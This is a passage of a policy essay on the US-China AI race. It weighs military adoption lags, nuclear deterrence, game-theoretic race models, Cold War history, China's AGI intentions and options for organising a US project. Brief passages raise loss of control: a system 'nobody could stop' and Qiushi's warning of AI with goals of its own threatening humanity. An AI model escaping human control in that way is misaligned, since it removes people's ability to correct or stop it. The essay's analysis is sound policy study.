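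The gap would also change if the United States slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer think the effect of a slowdown matters more than how many months behind China is today. If most of China's recent progress came from copying American models, a pause in the United States would slow China too, because there would be less to copy. If it came mainly from China's own work, China would catch up during the pause. By the same reasoning about copying, China would have better models to learn from if the United States sped up.

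### From better AI to military power

Even if the United States got far ahead and kept its methods secret, it would still have to turn better AI into military power, which in the past has taken a long time for technologies with many uses. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, which changed warfare through many separate uses, such as searchlights, radio, gun controls and radar, and by making factories more productive. The first industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their machines. Some of the most important military uses came in the Second World War.

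Part of the delay came from people resisting changes to how they worked. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Being first with one use of electricity did not bring Russia lasting power. Its military was the first to jam an enemy's radio signals in battle, in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, Russian forces had few telephones and sent messages that the Germans could read. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak electrical industry, which depended on foreign parts and had too few trained people. To check whether Russia was simply behind in every technology, they looked at submarines, which have far fewer uses than electricity, and found the Russian navy much closer to Britain's.

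If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its greatest military effects might not come until about the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that countries may now adopt new technology faster. Their study also predates systems that can do much of the work of adopting AI, such as rewriting software and redesigning production lines. A superintelligence might shorten the delay greatly, although factories would still take time to build and officers might still resist the changes. The comparison with electricity is better evidence against victory within six months than against a large advantage after ten years.

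Ding and Dafoe expect such technologies to favour whichever country has the broadest base of industry and skilled workers, contrary to the common view that they spread quickly and level the balance of power. So the theory does not imply that China would soon catch up, either. An American government that believed the theory would spend less on reaching AGI a few months early and more on training engineers and helping ordinary businesses and military units use AI.

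Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle than slow adoption, because a country can deter an attack if even a few of its weapons would survive. Suppose China had 300 warheads and an American strike had a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes were independent, the strike would destroy all 300 only about 5% of the time, and on average three would survive. Even with a 99.9% chance for each warhead, at least one would survive about one time in four. A single breakthrough, such as a way to see every submarine at once, might make the outcomes less independent, but no American president could test this before relying on it.

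Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, writes that a nuclear power worried about a rival's lead could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, hide weapons in the rival's country in advance, or move missile submarines into large lakes where enemy vessels cannot follow. Even if the leader built a perfect missile defence, the other country could smuggle bombs in by land or sea. A cyberattack on command systems would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

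Fearon allows one exception, which is AGI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders. He does not know what anyone could do about that. But he thinks that someone who assumes such godlike powers has no reason to race for them, since no safeguard would make it safe to give them even to one's own government. His argument is weakest on timing, because most of his countermeasures take time to put in place and a country that did not see the danger coming might start too late. That gives China a reason to begin now, and a public American race for dominance would warn it of the danger.

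### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues model how a lead affects each side's choices. In their model, one country may be ahead, and each either races or pauses. A country that pauses continues slowly with full precautions and can still win. If a country races and wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries. A safe win is worth 1, and with full winner-takes-all stakes a safe loss is worth 0. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured against the value of a win, so *C* = 2 means catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good.

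If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−lead/uncertainty)).

Two countries that are level have an even chance of winning. With an uncertainty of 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance. A country that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on it. So if the leader pauses and the laggard races, the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from about 12% to 38%.

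Each country then compares its average payoffs from racing and pausing. Against a racing laggard, the leader does better to pause if *C* is above

(0.85/0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

which is 1.35 with a lead of 0.2. Against a pausing leader, the laggard does better to pause only if *C* is above

(1/0.15) × (1 − e^−1.5) × *P* − 1,

which is 3.56. The exponent 1.5 is the 0.15 gain from racing divided by the uncertainty. Setting *P* to one half gives the thresholds for countries that are level.

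| Stable outcome | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| Leader pauses and laggard races | Never | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 3.56 |

The payoffs for *C* = 2 show why the two countries behave differently.

| Outcome, with *C* = 2 and a lead of 0.2 | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
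|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The leader does better to pause, whether or not the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and a careful win carries no risk. The laggard would probably lose a careful contest, so it gives up little by racing and does better to race even if the leader pauses. The leader's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6% but more than triples the laggard's chance of winning.

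This supports half of premise 4. A lead can free the United States to slow down for safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but it does not by itself make China stop racing. Even with a bigger lead of 0.5, when the laggard wins only about 3% of the time if the leader pauses, the laggard still races unless *C* is above 4.1.

Whether a lead makes mutual restraint easier depends on how much the two countries fear catastrophe. If *C* is 6, evenly matched countries might race out of mistrust. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, pauses too. If *C* is 3, evenly matched countries could both pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard that is 0.2 behind will race however much it trusts the leader. An American lead could therefore prevent an agreement that would have been possible between equals.

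A better offer could persuade the laggard to stop. If *C* is 2 and the leader promises that a safe loss will be worth just over a third of a win, the laggard does better to pause. Even if the leader had to give up as much value as it promised, its payoff would be about 0.58 instead of 0.51. China would have to trust the winner's promise, as in Aschenbrenner's deal, but he expects the lead to persuade China to stop, whereas here the offer would.

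These numbers depend on several simplifications. In the model, the countries choose once, and both know how bad a catastrophe would be and who is ahead. One of them always wins, even though Roussel and colleagues describe their uncertainty variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The laggard moves at the same speed whether or not there are new American models to copy. If a pause in the United States slowed China, its chance of winning would be lower than 38%.

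### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had the kind of lead that advocates want. Its nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. That was twice the two-year lead Aschenbrenner hopes for, and the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent during that time.

Stalin responded to the US lead in nuclear weapons by expanding the small Soviet programme rather than giving up. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he ordered a much larger effort under Lavrenty Beria, the former head of his secret police. The bombing had given the Soviet Union a reason to hurry and proof that the effort could succeed.

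The United States did not keep its secrets either. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and a younger physicist, Theodore Hall, separately leaked information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But its scientists could have built a bomb without help, and finding enough uranium was one of their biggest problems. Perfect security would probably have lengthened the US monopoly without making it permanent.

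American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, which was about four years too late. A country that wants to use a lead to work on safety has to know how much time it has.

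The United States did try to make a deal while it was ahead in nuclear weapons. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. Violators would face penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its weapons first, and distrusted an authority that it expected America and its allies to dominate. The plan had failed by the end of the year. Like Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, it would have required the weaker side to accept controls while the stronger side kept its advantage.

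The United States also did not use force to stop the Soviet programme, though Bertrand Russell and others proposed it. The country had only 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and its spies did not know where all the Soviet plants were. An attack would probably have started a war in which the Soviet army overran much of Western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Americans were also tired of war, and many would have seen a surprise attack on a recent ally as another Pearl Harbor.

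The US nuclear monopoly did not make Stalin obey the United States, or even prevent him from mounting serious challenges. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain but relied on an airlift to supply the city. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from going further.

Advocates can fairly reply that superintelligence might provide what the United States lacked in the 1940s, including better intelligence about its rival and enough weapons to win quickly. An early superintelligence might also design its own successor, which an early atomic bomb could not do. But the United States had an important advantage then, because the Soviet Union could not have destroyed New York in response. China can already destroy American cities, so a president considering using an AI lead to force China to stop would have to trust untested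 weapons far more than Harry Truman trusted the atomic bomb.

### Riding it out

After 1949, the United States could no longer hope to be the only nuclear power. Over time, it and the Soviet Union built forces that could survive an attack, such as missile submarines, so that neither could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller base their "AGI Rideout" strategy partly on this experience. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond.

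The strategy would make American data centres, companies and other parts of the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would be less likely to disrupt progress and a rival would have less reason to attempt one. It would also develop counters to the new weapons that AI might give an adversary. Frelinger and Mueller want to keep as many options open as possible in a world with advanced AI, whichever country develops it first.

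*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for the economy. Jackson measures a country's success by the benefits it gets from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a country that adopted AI slightly later but handled failures better could do better than one that adopted it first. He draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted, so it is worth preparing for accidents as well as trying to prevent them.

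Rideout makes most sense if AI improves in steps, China stays a few months behind, and nuclear deterrence survives. Each country can then tolerate the other's progress, and money spent on resilience is useful whoever is ahead. If the first superintelligence could defeat every rival within months, even very strong resilience might not protect the country that came second. But the United States could not be sure of coming first, and stronger defences might give it more time to respond. Loss of control is a larger gap in the strategy. Because Rideout does not try to slow progress towards AGI, it would need another way to prevent either country from building a system that nobody could stop.

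## Is China running the race that the argument assumes?

Premise 3 of the case for a national project is that China will race whatever the United States does. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claims that Chinese companies want to build AGI and that the Chinese state directs a programme to reach it first. Both could be true and premise 3 false if China is racing only in response to the United States.

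| Claim | What would support it | Public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies seek AGI | Founders' stated aims; research on general or self-improving systems | Strong |
| The state directs a programme to reach AGI first | A budget and a deadline; pooled computing; a rush to buy chips; secrecy about the best models | Weak, though the state funds some AGI research |
| China would continue if the United States held back | Records of what leaders say in private; refusal of a fair offer; no change when the United States slows down | Almost none, because the United States has not held back |

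### What Chinese companies want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, quotes similar statements by the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, three other leading Chinese AI companies. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went furthest in September 2025, when he said the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty and predicted that AI would go on to improve itself and surpass human intelligence.

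Chinese executives have commercial reasons to talk this way. Alibaba, for example, sells the cloud computing that such systems would need. But American executives have the same reasons, and few people doubt that OpenAI wants to build AGI.

When Chan wrote in February 2026, the main difference between Chinese and American executives was that the Chinese ones gave no short timetables. That difference may be shrinking. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

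They also seem less worried about coming second. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Beijing that once someone shows that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. A company that believes this can want AGI very much without thinking that the first country to build it wins everything.

### What the state is doing

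The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats Wu's speech and DeepSeek's success as signs that China's leaders now consider AGI attainable and necessary. But Wu runs Alibaba, a private company, so his speech is better evidence of its goals than of the leaders' views.

AGI rarely appears in Chinese government documents. Chan found one passing reference in the 2017 national AI plan and no direct reference in "AI+", an August 2025 initiative to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology at a 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, but did not mention AGI.

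The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo used the term in 2023, and an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* then contrasted it with AI that does one specific task. Chan concludes that officials mean something more modest by it than American companies do. But the same article also calls it "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively, which is quite close to the American idea.

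CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that China is spreading AI through its society faster than the United States while still pursuing AGI with state support. Chinese AGI research follows several routes at once, including large language models, brain-inspired systems, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Beijing and Chongqing have institutes for general AI, and *Wuhan's AI Development*, also from CSET, describes AGI initiatives in that city.

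Chan draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of institute, because a government hiding a crash programme would hardly advertise its interest in AGI. His argument counts against an entirely secret programme, but a government could also run open institutes alongside a hidden project. The institutes show that public money goes to AGI research, not that China is rushing to build AGI first.

Four American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google) invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, according to Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites in *Two Loops*. Bank of America's estimate for China was higher, at $98 billion. The gap does not prove that Beijing lacks interest, because these are mainly company budgets and export controls limit what Chinese companies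 can buy.

Chips provide a better test, because for a time Beijing could have imported more than it did, and a government racing to build AGI would probably have taken every chip it could get. After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to help its own chip industry (Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*). In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had still ordered few H200s (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

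Chan lists two more signs that would suggest a sprint: the state taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, or pushing companies to keep their best models secret. He saw neither in February. The evidence on secrecy has since become less clear. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, but a company can have ordinary commercial reasons to charge for its best model.

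This is good evidence against a sprint but much weaker evidence against a long race. A government that expected Washington to cut off its chip supply again might accept slower progress now in order to make its own chips. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes the middle position that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

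### A contest with no finish line

*Two Loops*, the commission's March 2026 paper, describes a different competition, in which American companies are betting on very large models while China is betting on wide use. Its author, Ngor Luong, writes that China's approach rests on a theory of leadership in which a country wins by using and improving AI everywhere and does not need a single breakthrough.

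The two loops of the title are ways that using AI helps improve it. In the digital loop, Chinese companies release open models, developers around the world adapt them, and the companies learn from the results. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by the time of the paper. In the physical loop, factories and robots use AI and produce data that can't be collected from the internet. Engineers use the data to improve the models, and the factories then use the better models for harder jobs. Because the models can be small, this loop needs fewer advanced chips, so American export controls do little to slow it.

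Some of the paper's own figures suggest the loops are not yet very powerful. In its example of a factory in Guangdong, AI inspection saves about $140,000 a year. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in late 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data on China were less complete. Chinese data-security law also makes it hard for companies to share the data the loops depend on.

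Being first is less decisive in an industrial contest of this kind than in a race to AGI. Abraham and colleagues' model depends on a sudden break, after which one country has AGI and the other does not. A factory that is a year late can still adopt AI, though it loses a year of higher output. As Chan puts it, nobody "won" the internet. The industrial contest has many rounds, so each country can respond to what the other did in the last one. Both countries can also gain at the same time.

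If this is the contest China is in, a crash programme for AGI would be a poor response, because the United States could build the best model in the world and still have fewer useful robots than China. Luong's suggestions are mostly about open models, technical standards, industrial use and worker training, and the paper does not repeat the call for a Manhattan Project.

Many Chinese researchers, though, think the physical loop could itself lead to AGI, so China may be competing over AGI as well as factories. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* translates a passage in which Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (now called Z.ai), describes building a "brain", giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from what happens when it acts. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) reports that Beijing expects real dominance in AI to come from machines that can work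 on their own in the physical world. The draft of the latest five-year plan that Luong quotes also calls on China to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence", partly through embodied AI.

An industrial programme could therefore turn into an AGI programme without looking much different from outside. This would complicate an arms-control agreement, because a limit on the largest training runs would restrict the American route to AGI more than the Chinese one.

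Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy out of preference or necessity. More chips would change little if officials prefer wide use, but if they settled for it because they could not get enough chips, China might start racing for AGI as soon as its own factories could supply them.

### Would China stop if the United States did?

Chinese leaders have said more about the danger of losing control of AI than the case for a national project usually assumes. Xi told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Three days earlier, *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI with goals of its own that could threaten human survival.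 Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, according to jacquesthibs.

In the models above, a country that sees a large enough danger prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. These statements make it more plausible that China is such a country, but they do not prove it. *Qiushi* did not call for slower development. Beijing may think that its own AI is safe because the party controls the companies. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as preoccupied with AI they can monitor and steer, which could make them either more afraid of an uncontrollable system or too confident that they would never build one. A country that is behind also has a reason to recommend caution to the leading country.

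The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Officials held a first session in September as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month the governments announced a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

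After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Trump said they would create "joint guardrails". He had also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

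None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. A country could keep people in charge of its missiles and still race to superintelligence, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence for or against premise 3. An incident channel is useful in any of the games, since even a country that is racing wants to avoid an accidental war. An offer to slow down would test the premise if it required both sides to give something up and let each check on the other. Neither government has made such an offer, so nobody knows whether China would refuse one.

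### Could an American project start the race?

Even if China is not racing now, it could start if the United States announced that it was racing to dominate the world through AGI. Aschenbrenner expected American progress to make Beijing take AGI seriously. Critics reply that his essays help bring about the race he describes.

Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, made this argument in 2024. He draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. Sears used the idea of "securitisation", in which leaders persuade an audience that a threat to the survival of something it values justifies setting aside normal political limits. States have a reason to restrain themselves together when leaders present a danger as a threat to everyone, but each state tries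 to get ahead when leaders present it as a threat to the nation. In Sears's cases, efforts to protect humanity failed when the focus on national survival prevailed, as it did in the 1940s over international control of atomic energy.

According to Futerman, Aschenbrenner uses the national version. *Situational Awareness* contains the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times, and it mostly presents China, not superintelligence, as the enemy. Futerman thinks this framing would also defeat Aschenbrenner's plan to get ahead and then pause for safety, because officials who had spent years treating AI supremacy as a matter of survival would find it hard to stop, even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

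The word counts prove little, and Sears's cases don't show that the choice of words decided the outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union were already becoming rivals when they failed to agree on atomic energy. The ozone treaty succeeded partly because industry could replace the harmful chemicals at a reasonable cost. But the argument about momentum is persuasive, since a large project creates companies, jobs and careers that depend on it continuing.

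The idea of an AI race has already influenced American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Chan adds that this belief became an important reason for export controls on chips. China has responded by trying to build its own chip industry, but seeking self-sufficiency in chips is not the same as racing to AGI.

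Announcing a national project could start a race. Suppose that China has the stag hunt payoffs in RAND's example, so it should hold back if it thinks the United States is more than 80% likely to do the same. At first it puts that chance at 85% and holds back. Washington then announces a national project, China's estimate falls to 60%, and China races. American officials see a Chinese programme and conclude that their assumption about China was right. If China had been in a prisoner's dilemma, it would have raced with or without the announcement.

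Supporters of a project can reply that China's ambitions are much older than *Situational Awareness*. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on the new five-year plan, notes that Beijing has wanted to advance in high technology for decades. China's 2017 AI plan came five years before ChatGPT. On this view, China would be no less ambitious if the United States stayed silent, and it would have time to catch up if the United States held back. A government that misrepresented its laboratories' work in a dialogue could gain a great deal from a rival that trusted it.

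The history shows that China would want to be good at AI whatever Americans said, but not that it would race to AGI, which the 2017 plan barely mentions. That plan also came after a foreign success in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, so even the early record is compatible with China reacting to what others do. The risk that China would exploit American restraint is real, but it is a reason not to hold back without inspections rather than a reason to announce a race.

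Announcing a US project would probably have a different effect now than in 2024. Chinese officials can now read about an intelligence explosion in their own party's journal, so they would learn less from the announcement about what AI might do. They would still learn how the United States intended to use AI, and they might find that more alarming.

### Two countries that cannot tell

The evidence leaves each government unsure what the other wants, and this uncertainty alone can cause a race. Suppose both countries have the stag hunt payoffs, so each would get 6 if both held back and only 5.6 if it raced alone. Neither can see the other's payoffs. Each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other prefers restraint and a 30% chance that the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will race regardless.

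Holding back is then worth at most 4.92 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2.4), even if a rival that prefers restraint is certain to hold back. Racing against the same rival is worth 5.12 (0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 4). So both countries race and get 4 each, although both wanted to hold back and would have got 6 each if both had done so.

Both kinds of country race in this example, so an observer would see the same behavior that a prisoner's dilemma produces. Watching China race should therefore leave Washington's estimate at 70%.

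Knowing more about what the other country wants may not be enough, because each government also needs to know what the other believes about it. Washington might become 90% sure that China preferred restraint, above the 80% it needs. But if Beijing did not know this and still expected Washington to race out of mistrust, Beijing would race too. If Washington understood Beijing's position, it would then have to race as well.

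Friendly statements are weak evidence of China's intentions, because a country planning to cheat can make them too. Suppose Washington offers mutual inspections of the largest AI projects. A China that preferred restraint might have an 80% chance of accepting, while one that meant to race might have only a 10% chance, because inspectors could expose it. If China accepted, Washington's estimate that it preferred restraint would rise from 70% to about 95%. If China refused, the estimate would fall to about 34%, and advocates of a national project would have much better evidence for premise 3.

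## Would one government project serve the US better than several companies?

Even if the race is real and the United States has to win it, the government may not have to build AGI, since American companies have led so far without a government project. Premise 5, that only the government can secure the lead, depends on two further claims. The first is that the companies would lose or waste the lead if they stayed separate, and the second is that a government project would do better, even allowing for the problems it would create.

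Talk of a race makes it easy to miss the difference between a company's interests and its country's. The leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but the Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, considers it misleading to treat countries as if they were in the same kind of fight. Four companies that keep overtaking each other may serve the United States well, even though each would rather have the market to itself.

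### Four ways to organise the work

The government could help the companies protect their work and otherwise leave them alone. It could also give them large contracts, as the US-China commission proposed. It could merge the leading laboratories into one project under state direction, as Aschenbrenner expects, or own the companies outright.

| | Companies with security help | Large contracts | One merged project | State ownership |
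|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Today's pace | Faster if power or chips are the bottleneck | One gain from pooled computing, then a risk of bureaucracy | Depends on whether researchers stay |
| Protection from theft | Good if standards are high | Good if contracts demand it | Fewer systems to guard, but a more tempting target | No better unless the state also merges or secures the companies |
| Safety | Rivals may cut corners unless the law stops them | Similar, though a big customer can insist on tests | No race at home, but everything depends on one leadership | Less pressure for profit, more from politics |
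| Signal to China | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Power at home | With a few company heads | With company heads and officials | With one organisation close to the president | With the government |

Ownership matters less than the word "nationalisation" suggests. A state could own four companies and let them compete, or own none and direct them all. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the most extreme of many forms of state control, and argues that what matters is who holds the models, who may release them and who has the final say.

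Some people want public ownership for reasons unrelated to China. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. That may be a sensible way to rescue something useful, but it doesn't support taking over companies that are succeeding financially.

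### Ending the race at home

A merger would end the race among American companies. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) shows why fewer competitors might mean less danger.

In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety level does.

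Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win, but it also takes on extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win without reducing safety, so it has less to lose by reducing it. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or on full safety if that is above 1.

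Suppose there are four American companies and one Chinese company, and a merger reduces the five teams to two. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Five teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The comparison between the columns favours the merger in every row. This comparison is more useful than the percentages themselves, which mean little because nobody knows what *μ* is for AGI.

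It also assumes that enmity stays the same. American companies presumably mind losing to each other less than the US government would mind losing to China. In the first row, the danger depends on *e* multiplied by *n*, so going from five teams to two doesn't reduce it if enmity rises by a factor of 2.5, say from 0.4 to 1. Enmity might well rise that much if officials had justified the project to Congress as the way to beat China.

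More teams can be safer, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

A law might end the domestic race just as effectively as a merger. Suppose two companies play the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and each chooses at the start to be always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe work carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything, both companies do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe. But mutual safety is stable only if that chance is above about 52%, because a company that is unsafe alone expects to win the whole final prize, worth 100. Between those two figures, the companies are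 in a prisoner's dilemma.

A single owner of both companies would choose safety at any risk above 13%. Separate companies would do the same if the penalty for unsafe work were high enough. When the risk is 20%, a penalty of 50 makes safety the better choice for each company whatever the other does. A regulator would have to be able to tell safe work from unsafe work, as would the managers of a merged project.

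Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies but doubts that the difference would be large, because teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

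A merger would also leave China in the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg (2026) studies companies that profit from advancing a technology but risk a disaster that would end everyone's profits. Rivals that can see each other's progress never stop earlier than a monopolist would, and they may go further. This supports a merger only if it creates a monopoly, and an American project would not have a monopoly with a Chinese rival a few months behind.

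### What each side should know about the other

In the table above, the danger with two teams rises from 0% to 42% as the teams learn more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but takes more risks to stay in front if a rival is just behind. Armstrong and colleagues therefore consider it safest if nobody knows how capable anyone is. But they also find that when skill and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

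Two newer models suggest an argument against a secret project, although the preceding point looks like an argument for one. Fudenberg finds that rivals push the technology further when their information about each other is out of date. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain a safe pace under a wider range of conditions if the capabilities of unreleased AI systems are public, because if one company sped up, the other would soon do the same in response.

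The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose their safety level once, with no agreement to protect and no chance to respond. In the newer models, companies keep adjusting their speed, and they hold back partly because a rival would notice if they sped up. So secrecy may reduce the danger when nothing can stop the race, but it removes one of the main reasons for restraint when the two countries could agree to slow down. Before choosing a secret project, Washington would need to be fairly sure that no such agreement was possible.

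### When a crash programme works

In 1932, the US government could have spent 40% of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what tasks were involved in building one. By 1942, physicists had broken the problem into separate tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and large teams could work on all of them at once. Levin and Maas (2020) use this example in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* to explain when a crash programme makes sense.

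Levin and Maas call this the problem's "surface area". When it is small, progress waits for a few people to have the right idea, and hiring thousands more does not help. When it is large, money buys time. They list six signs that AGI has reached this stage:

- Researchers agree on the remaining problems.
- They can predict how much progress a given amount of money or computing will bring.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
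- Teams can try several approaches at once.
- Tests give quick results.
- Laboratories and governments start to behave as if the goal is within reach.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has already misjudged once whether AGI was feasible. From 1983 to 1993, its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $100 million a year pursuing something like AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it.

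The signs of an imminent sprint to AGI are much stronger now than in 2020. Companies spend heavily on chips because they expect better models in return, and a computer can check much of the work in programming and mathematics within minutes. The laboratories' behaviour has changed most. In 2020, no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, which Levin and Maas took as evidence against an imminent sprint.

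Another assumption behind arguments for a national project was that only a rich state could pay for a crash programme. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of national income, which would be about $120 billion a year now. Four American companies invested nearly three times as much in AI in 2025, $350 billion or more, so private investors are already paying for something like a crash programme. A government project would have to offer something other than money, or spend a far larger share of national income than either historical programme did.

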